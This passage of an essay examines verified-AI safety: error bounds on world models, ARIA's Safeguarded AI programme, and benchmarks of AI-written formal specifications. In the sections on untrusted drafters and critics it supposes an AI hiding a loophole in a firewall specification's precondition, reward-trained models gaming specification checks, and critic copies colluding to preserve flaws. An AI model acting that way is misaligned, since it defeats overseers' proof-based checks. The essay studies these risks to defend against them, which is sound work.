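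The method works here because there is a limit to how fast people can move, but it doesn't transfer well to a system that gives advice. A person might do almost anything after reading an answer, including something terrible, so if the world model allows every reaction, the verifier has to reject every answer. To permit any advice, the engineers must rule out some reactions or give them low probabilities, which requires the theory of human behaviour they had hoped to avoid.

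### A small error, repeated

A world model can also allow for its own mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this in a footnote. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system will then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

The result depends heavily on the number of steps:

| Chance of an error per step (ε) | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
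|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0000001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A model that is 99.99% accurate at each step therefore gives a guarantee of only about 37% over 10,000 steps. A car that makes ten decisions a second reaches 10,000 in 17 minutes. For a 99.9% guarantee over that period, the error rate per step, ε, has to be about 0.0000001. A car driven for an hour a day makes about 13 million decisions a year, so even at that error rate the guarantee for the year is about 27%.

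The real chance of success may be much better than this, because many wrong predictions do no harm. Errors may also cluster. If ε is 0.0001 and the model's predictions for each journey are either all right or all wrong, the chance of a journey without errors is 99.99%.

But the formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the chance of an error is at most ε at every step, even after a long run without one. If the engineers know only that the average chance at each step is at most ε, they can guarantee only that the chance of no errors in n steps is at least 1 − nε. With an ε of 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, that lower bound is zero.

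Someone also has to show that ε is as small as claimed, which takes evidence from outside the proof. If a test finds no errors in N independent steps, ε is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that ε is below 0.0000001 would therefore take 30 million steps without an error, or about 35 days of continuous driving at ten steps a second. A company could do that if it had some way to recognise an error, but the result would apply only to driving conditions like those in the test.

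"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests two ways to limit the damage from a wrong model. The first is to deploy a system for a short period, then stop it unless it passes verification again. When ε is 0.0001, cutting a deployment from 10,000 steps to 100 raises the guarantee from 37% to 99%. But over a hundred consecutive periods the guarantee falls back to 37%, because repeating a proof with the same model doesn't make the model more accurate. The pauses are useful if people use them to compare the model's predictions with what happened and correct the model.

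The other is to monitor the system while it runs, as Seshia and colleagues suggest for cars, and switch it off or hand control to a backup when events stop matching the model. This works best where there is some warning. On an electricity grid, for example, demand may drift from the forecast for some time before anything breaks.

### A planner that finds the model's mistakes

The formula treats errors as random, but a system that searches for the best plan can make them much more common, just as an assistant that tries many answers finds the gaps in a harm filter. Suppose a map of ten million roads has one mistake, a bridge that doesn't exist. A driver who wanders at random will probably never come near it, but a route planner may send many drivers there because the bridge looks like the shortest way across the river.

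Suppose a planner compares 100,000 plans at each step, and each plan has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of looking safe in the model when it is dangerous. If the planner chooses such a plan whenever there is one, the chance of an error at each step is about 1%, and the guaranteed probability of having made no error falls below one half after 70 steps. The planner might well choose such plans, because ignoring a real danger can make a plan quicker or cheaper.

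The formula still holds as long as ε is the chance of an error in the situations that this planner brings about. But then nobody can measure ε in advance by testing the model on ordinary situations, and a better planner needs a new measurement. The guarantee may be weakest for the most capable systems, which worry Dalrymple and colleagues most.

Omohundro argued that engineers build bridges that last for centuries by following precise rules, and that AI systems should prove that their designs follow such rules too. Better theory has helped make bridges safer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade later. A commenter replied to Omohundro that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that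 obeys every rule and exploits whatever the rules leave out.

Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of adversaries, so that even an exhaustive search finds no exception. This is much better than assuming that errors are rare, but the search may still find an action that the model of the world doesn't contain, such as an attack that flips bits in memory.

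He also uses Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a system is safe, there must be a proof of it. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. But if a bridge is safe because of something the axioms leave out, such as the clay under its piers, there may be no proof that it is safe. There could also be a valid proof of safety for a bridge that a ship can knock down, if the axioms leave out ships.

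The level 4 proposal offers a partial remedy. It requires the system to be safe within the model and also to stay in conditions where the model is known to be accurate. A route planner could keep to roads that someone has driven in the past month, which would exclude the imaginary bridge. For a physics model, the condition could be a limit on energy. A similar condition is harder to think of for a model of how people react to advice, because nobody has listed the conversations in which such a model is reliable.

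### What happened to Britain's £59 million programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme, which gave Dalrymple, Ammann's predecessor as director, the chance to try these ideas on a large scale. The programme's first thesis, published in February 2024, set out Dalrymple's plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep another AI within agreed limits by checking proofs about its effects.

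The programme set out to challenge three common beliefs: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that an AI system trained to meet such a specification would not be competitive, and that nobody would use it. To challenge the first, Dalrymple wanted tools that would let experts on power grids or epidemics write models and specifications without being mathematicians. One sample specification limits the probability that a controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the controller had done nothing.

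Dalrymple's thesis also lists criteria for a suitable first application. Scientists should already understand the system and be able to measure it, and small differences in its starting conditions should not make predictions unreliable. The difficulty should come from the system having many parts. These criteria exclude the cases where Dickson's objections are strongest. Success with an electricity grid would have been evidence that people can specify safety for some physical systems, but little evidence that they can do so for a new virus or a conversation.

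By April 2025, ARIA was backing nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, which works on the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chain.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple stopped the search for a team to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that each leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that he would choose no team. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools for modelling and proof.

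ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. Ammann's programme was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA, this plan was based on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and AI progress had proved that assumption wrong.

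In the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann says the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and countries had become less likely to agree in time on a system of gatekeepers. The programme would now try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had said that results come faster in information technology and that more people were becoming capable of sophisticated attacks.

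Ammann's team explains in a call for proposals why this field suits formal methods. In "pure cyber", attackers can only send bits through wires, so it is possible in principle to describe everything they might do. The definition excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical leaks such as power consumption. The team estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all such attacks would still leave most of the cost.

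The call warns that, even within these limits, a specification may be incomplete, the description of the attacker may omit real attacks, and assumptions in the trusted base may fail. Each system will therefore go through eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify it, one for an independent red team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, worth £22 million in total, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

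ARIA's stated reasons for moving from power grids to computer security concern the speed of AI, the politics of gatekeepers and the urgency of cyberattacks. Critics might see the move as an admission that they were right about specification, but none of these reasons supports that. ARIA did not report that any team had tried and failed to specify the safety of a physical system. The existing physical projects may run to their planned end, and Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools improve.

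The change doesn't help the advocates' case either. ARIA has postponed the demonstration that would have tested the first of the three beliefs, and has chosen a field where it says the whole range of possible attacks is easier to describe. Good results there would add to the evidence from seL4 and Signal, but would not show that anyone can write an adequate world model for a hospital.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme now funds tools that help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them, and research on how the people affected by a system can agree on what it should be allowed to do.

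## AI systems that write specifications

Advocates of verified AI hope that AI might also help write the specifications, which may be the main thing people have to trust. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI writes specifications, though mostly for small programs.

### A proof in a day

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is roughly that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time, so they are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at their peak. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, dates the Lean version of the proof to the following day. OpenAI announced the result a week later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it calls such manuscripts raw research data that people still have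 to turn into understanding.

Formalising a long proof in Lean used to be slow work for experts. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that changed in the summer of 2026. In May, Meta's attempt to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 of the published papers.

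New results have become cheap too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the results OpenAI released on 6 October each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The release covered 372 open problems, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

This is a small job for some of them. The formal statement of a new theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, takes nine lines. It uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging the statement. Mathematicians had also agreed long before what the theorem should say, whereas someone who orders a program often hasn't decided exactly what it should do.

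### Dickson's forecast

In 2024 Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs much more than with the modelling and specification that come first. Tegmark and Omohundro expected artificial general intelligence to help with both. Dickson replied that, by the usual definition, such an AI is only as good as a human expert. Human experts had already spent something like millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning without producing models good enough for the proofs that advocates want. Adding many more equally good experts might not change that. Dickson concluded that major help would come only with superintelligence, if at all, and that this would be too late for threats that already exist.

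Dickson was right that AI would be good at proofs. The argument that AI won't solve problems people have already worked hard on looks weaker now that AI has proved a conjecture experts had worked on since 1991.

But mathematics gives an AI unusually good feedback. An AI writing a proof in Lean can check whether a step is valid within minutes, and can try again thousands of times. Testing a model of how a virus affects the body requires an experiment, which may take months or be too dangerous to do. Dickson's forecast therefore still looks reasonable for subjects like virology, where progress depends on slow evidence.

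Specifications of ordinary programs fall in between. Lean cannot check whether a specification matches what the user wanted, but the user can often tell from a few examples.

### From one example to every input

Lahiri proposes to build on this with "intent formalization", which automatically translates what a user informally wants into formal specifications that a computer can check. A request for a program is usually incomplete, unlike the text of a theorem being translated into Lean, so part of the job is to find out what the user left open.

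Take the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". From the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number. Or the user might want 1, 3, 4, without any number that occurred twice. Language models usually write the first program without asking. If the user wanted the second, there are four levels at which to specify it:

- A test gives one input and the right output, here 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4.
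- A code contract states a general condition, which the computer checks each time the program runs.
- A logical contract can also use conditions that a computer cannot check by running them, such as statements about infinitely many numbers. A verifier proves that the program meets the contract for every input.
- A domain-specific language is a specialised notation in which the description is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it.

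Lahiri does not recommend a full specification for all software. A few tests of the most likely misunderstandings take little effort and may be enough for a website, while a team building a cryptographic library can justify the work of writing logical contracts. Contracts can also be useful without a proof. In a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an older tool for finding such conditions had missed.

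For the second reading of the request, Lahiri gives this contract:

every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and
every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output

The output 1, 3, 4 satisfies this specification for removing duplicates. So does 1, 1, 3, 4, because the specification limits how often a number occurs in the input but not in the output.

### Three ways to test a specification

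Researchers check a specification S by asking whether it accepts good outputs, rejects bad ones, and agrees with an expert's version R:

accepts good outputs: S(x, y) is true for every test input x and its right output y
rejects bad outputs: S(x, y′) is false when someone replaces y with a wrong output y′
agrees with the expert: for all x and y, S(x, y) is true exactly when R(x, y) is

Lahiri calls the first property soundness and the second completeness. Both can be tested before anyone writes the program. In one evaluation, automated checks of this kind found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two that were self-contradictory because of copying errors.

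The result of the second check depends on which wrong outputs are tested. Lahiri's contract rejects [1, 3] (a number is missing), [1, 2, 3, 4] (the 2 should have been removed) and [1, 3, 4, 9] (the 9 should not be there). A tester who tried only these three would give the contract a perfect score. Lahiri wants the wrong outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make, which requires knowing what those mistakes are.

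The number of tests matters too. For the task of finding the whole-number part of a square root, one benchmark supplies 5 right outputs and 13 wrong ones. If a specification accepts 5% of wrong outputs, and the 13 are a random sample of them, it will reject all 13 about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

Agreement with an expert's version is the strongest of the three checks, because a proof of it covers every input and output. It requires a specification that an expert has already written, so it is used mainly in benchmarks. Two of these, both in Lean, are Verina (189 tasks) and CLEVER (161 tasks). CLEVER counts a generated specification as correct only if it is proved equivalent to an expert's version, which the model doesn't see. Verina also accepts agreement with the expert's version on test cases when no proof is found.

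### How often AI gets it right

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuxSpec*, wanted a check that took little enough compute to use as a training signal, but many good specifications cannot be run. For example, "r is the largest whole number whose square is at most n" is a claim about infinitely many numbers. A computer can check "r² ≤ n < (r + 1)²" with two multiplications, and a short proof shows that the two are equivalent. Wang and colleagues had AI write specifications in both forms, one for people to read and one to run on tests, and had AI agents prove that the two forms agree.

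They did this for 3,037 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and kept 300 as a test set. The test gives a model each problem in ordinary language, with some examples. The model's specification counts as correct if the file compiles, the specification classifies every test case correctly, and other AI models approve it. Those models check for missing requirements and for specifications that merely repeat a method of computing the answer.

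The models also had to write code for the same problems, which counted as correct if it passed the tests and the judges. Wang and colleagues ran both tasks on Verina as well, this time without examples in the prompt. The table gives the success rates of three leading models on the first attempt:

| Model | AuxSpec test, specification | AuxSpec test, code | Verina, specification | Verina, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
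| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 93.0% | 77.8% | 57.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 80.0% | 42.1% | 16.3% |

Writing specifications is harder than writing code on one test and easier on the other. Different grading standards probably explain part of this difference. AuxSpec requires both forms of the specification and the judges' approval, while Verina only requires a specification to agree with the expert's version on the test cases. These scores don't show which task is harder in general.

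Proof was the easiest step. After people corrected the faulty definitions, AI agents proved that the two forms agree for all 3,037 problems and that the reference programs are correct for all 300 problems in the test set. The agents had unlimited attempts, so comparing these results with first attempts is a little unfair. Still, the results are nearly the opposite of what Tegmark and Omohundro expected when they called code and proof the two really hard steps.

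Before training, a fairly small open model wrote acceptable specifications on the first attempt for 4.5% of the test problems. After training, it did so for 65.7%, more than any of the leading models. On Verina, with examples in the prompt, the trained model reached 92% for both specifications and code. Dickson's claim that there is little evidence of AI helping with specification is out of date, at least for programs of this size.

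Examples helped other models too. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for specifications on Verina rose from 42% to 85% when the prompt included test cases. This fits Lahiri's view that a few well-chosen tests can convey much of what someone wants, but a person has to know the right outputs to write the tests.

The scores are also somewhat too high. When two of the researchers read 100 specifications that had passed every automatic check, they judged 90 of them correct. If that share holds generally, the trained model's real success rate on the AuxSpec test is about 59%. A 10% error rate is tolerable for a single exercise, but it compounds across a program. If a program has 50 functions, each with its own specification, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is about 0.5%.

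### A contract that excludes every input

All ten mistakes were in the same part of the specification, the precondition, which states which inputs count as valid. A verified program with precondition P and postcondition Q satisfies

for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, program(x)) is true

If no input satisfies the precondition P, every program meets this specification. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote such a specification in *Beyond Type-checking*. It scored perfectly on the usual tests because it accepted every good output and rejected every bad one, yet it accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. They propose a separate score for the share of required inputs that a specification accepts, but they did not measure how often AI makes this mistake. Wang and colleagues' review suggests that preconditions deserve attention, though some of the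 ten may have allowed too much rather than too little.

Nair and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for all 350 Verina and CLEVER tasks, using four set-ups. Depending on the set-up, 85% to 96% of the Verina specifications and 69% to 90% of the CLEVER ones were valid Lean, which shows only that Lean accepts their grammar. On Verina, specifications from the best set-up passed the tests of good and bad outputs on 95 of 189 tasks, and those from the other three passed on 61, 29 and none. The researchers have no such results for CLEVER, and they did not test code or proofs.

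Many of the recorded failures on Verina were due to the testing software rather than the model. Of 469 failures, 357 came with an error in that software. For one task, to sort a list and remove duplicates, the model's specification required the output to be in strictly ascending order and to contain exactly the numbers in the input. That specification is correct and avoids the mistake in the vericoding specification that accepted an empty list. It scored zero on all 20 tests because the software could not evaluate it.

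The expert versions contain mistakes too. A CLEVER task asks for the area of a triangle with base a and height h, and its specification has a bracket in the wrong place:

intended: (if a = 0, then area = 0) and (if a ≠ 0, then 2 × area / a = h)
written: if a = 0, then (area = 0 and (if a ≠ 0, then 2 × area / a = h))

The written version sets no requirement for the area of a triangle whose base is not zero. As Nair and colleagues point out, it accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification correctly required an area of 3, but no proof could show that it was equivalent to the expert's, so it would fail by CLEVER's standard.

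Nair and colleagues seem to have missed a second case. For a task to add x and y, they treat the expert's specification as equivalent to ordinary addition. As they print it, however, it requires only that some number r exist such that, if the program returns r, then r − x − y = 0. Any number the program does not return satisfies this condition, so every program passes. Even specialists in specification can see what a line of logic was meant to say and miss what it says.

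### Testing a specification of real-world safety

All these checks rely on someone knowing the right answers. Suppose an AI drafts a safety specification for the hospital robot, and the hospital wants to test the specification before anyone uses it in a proof.

The hospital could use records of journeys on which nobody got hurt as its known good cases. But on some of those journeys, the robot may have passed a doorway too fast when nobody happened to come out. A good specification should reject those journeys, but the rejections would count as mistakes if every journey without an injury were labeled good.

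The bad cases are harder to collect. With a list of numbers, a computer can make thousands of wrong outputs by changing or deleting an item, and each one is wrong regardless of its effects. A robot's movement is dangerous only because of what it causes, so somebody has to predict the results to label it, which requires the world model that the hospital is trying to check. In medical advice, changing "two tablets" to "three" may be harmless for one drug and deadly for another, so an expert has to label each change.

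Accident reports provide reliable bad cases, but only of kinds that have already happened. Engineers can invent others, but they will probably think of collisions and may not think of a robot that stops, as designed, in front of a team running to a patient in cardiac arrest. A specification that prohibits only collisions would then pass their tests.

There is no expert's version of the specification. If the hospital asked a nurse, a lift engineer and a lawyer, it would get three partial answers. The expert's formula was wrong even for a triangle, and in that case people could find the mistake because everyone agrees on a triangle's area.

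AI can still help here. Its training data covers more accidents than any engineer has read about, and it might well suggest the resuscitation team. Adding such cases to the list is valuable, but nobody can measure how much is still missing. Experts could estimate that about 10% of the accepted specifications on the AuxSpec test were wrong, but they can't make a similar estimate for a specification of harm because nobody can check the answers.

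### When nobody trusts the AI that writes the draft

A small checker can confirm a proof written by an untrusted AI, but nothing similar exists for specifications. An AI trying to hide a weakness in a program would therefore do better to put it in the specification, because the program could then have a valid proof and still contain the weakness.

The precondition would be a good place for it. Suppose an AI drafts the specification of a firewall, a program that decides which data may enter a network:

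for every well-formed packet p, if the firewall admits p, then p is on the permitted list

If a definition of "well-formed" many pages earlier leaves out packets with one unusual setting, a firewall can let all those packets through and still meet the specification. Someone who finds this gap cannot tell whether the AI planned it, because an honest mistake would look the same. The misplaced bracket in the triangle specification, for example, was presumably an accident.

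An AI can cause this kind of trouble without planning to. Wang and colleagues rewarded their models for specifications that passed the tests and the judges, which could also reinforce flawed specifications that happened to pass. To guard against this, they gave no reward for answers copied from the test cases and ignored tests that were true whatever the model wrote. Their review suggests that these precautions largely worked for programming exercises, where they could read the results and recognise a mistake. A model trained in the same way on specifications of harm might learn to write ones that merely sound thorough, and reviewers would find this much harder to notice.

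One response is to have other AI systems criticise the draft. The AuxSpec judges did this, but they missed mistakes in 31 problems that had also passed every test. The agents exposed these mistakes when they tried to prove that the two forms of each specification agree. If a tenth of drafts are wrong and a critic overlooks a tenth of the mistakes, only 1% of drafts get through with a mistake. But two models that learned from similar texts may overlook similar mistakes. If the critic overlooks half of the first model's mistakes, the figure is 5%. If the two are copies of one model and both act to preserve the flaw, it could be 10%.

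Critics are more useful when they have to produce evidence. A critic of the firewall specification could write a firewall that admits a dangerous packet and prove that this firewall meets the specification, which would show that the specification is too weak. Nobody needs to trust the critic, because the proof checker confirms the proof and a person only has to see that the packet is dangerous. The DeepMind team did something similar when it put old bugs back into Signal. If the critic finds nothing, the specification may be good, or the critic may have missed a flaw or hidden one.

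### Asking about the cases where drafts disagree

People are better at judging examples than formulas. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, takes advantage of this. It has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those inputs.

In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program that returns the elements two lists share. TiCoder prompts the user to say whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user says no, which shows that each shared number should appear only once, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. If every answer removes half of the candidates, ten answers can pick one program out of 1,024.

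In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also found the work less tiring with TiCoder. The difference in accuracy is large, although the study was small and used benchmark problems.

The same method works for specifications. Given two drafts S and T, a computer can search for a case that one accepts and the other rejects:

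find x and y such that S(x, y) is true and T(x, y) is false, or the other way round

Comparing drafts also helps when the AIs may not be trustworthy. If at least one draft is right, every wrong draft disagrees with it somewhere. A person who can judge the disputed cases will eventually find the flaw in the firewall specification without knowing which AI is honest, provided the search for disagreements reaches the unusual packets.

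A search for disagreements between drafts will miss anything that all the drafts leave out. In 9 of the 300 problems in the AuxSpec test set, the two forms of the specification agreed but both misread the problem. Drafts from different companies' models, or from models with different instructions, should share fewer omissions, but they may all leave out a danger that nobody has described in writing.

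The person also has to know the answer. If two drafts of a DNA screening rule disagree about a sequence that no one has ever made, a biologist may not know which draft is right. Two drafts of a rule for an assistant's advice might disagree about whether to tell a novelist that a book is bad. Everyone can understand that question, but people will answer it differently.

### Auditors, and whose preferences count

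ARIA's programme includes research on both difficulties. The auditing tools that Ammann wants would show people edge cases and counterexamples. Other tools would help people say what they want when their knowledge is partial, hard to put into words, or spread across several people. For example, nobody may think to ask the nurses who know that children play in the corridor, and the nurses may not realise that this matters to an engineer.

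If this works, a small group of people could supervise a much larger number of AI agents. Their supervision would depend heavily on how the tools choose what to show, because people cannot read everything the agents produce. An auditor who sees the twenty top-ranked edge cases is relying on whatever ranked them. If an AI did the ranking, that AI belongs in the trusted base. Auditors could reduce this dependence by also reading a random sample of the material the ranking left out.

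A specification also records choices about which people disagree, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Besides discussion among the people affected, Ammann's programme covers mathematical methods for combining their preferences, including bargaining solutions. One well-known bargaining solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the option with the largest product of each side's gains, compared with what each would have if they failed to agree. Suppose patients who are waiting for medicine and people who use the corridor rate three speeds for the hospital robot, compared with having no robot:

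| Speed | Gain to patients | Gain to people in the corridor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Walking pace | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The method picks medium speed. Once someone has the numbers, a computer can prove that this is the right choice by Nash's rule. But someone has to get the numbers from people who may exaggerate, decide whether visitors and cleaners count as one group or two, and choose the alternative to measure the gains against. Like the choice of a default in the definitions of harm, this last choice can change the result.

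Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". An AI could interview far more of those people than any committee could, and ask each about the cases where the drafts disagree. But a patient and a cleaner may give different answers even when neither draft contains a mistake, and the hospital still has to decide which draft the robot will follow.
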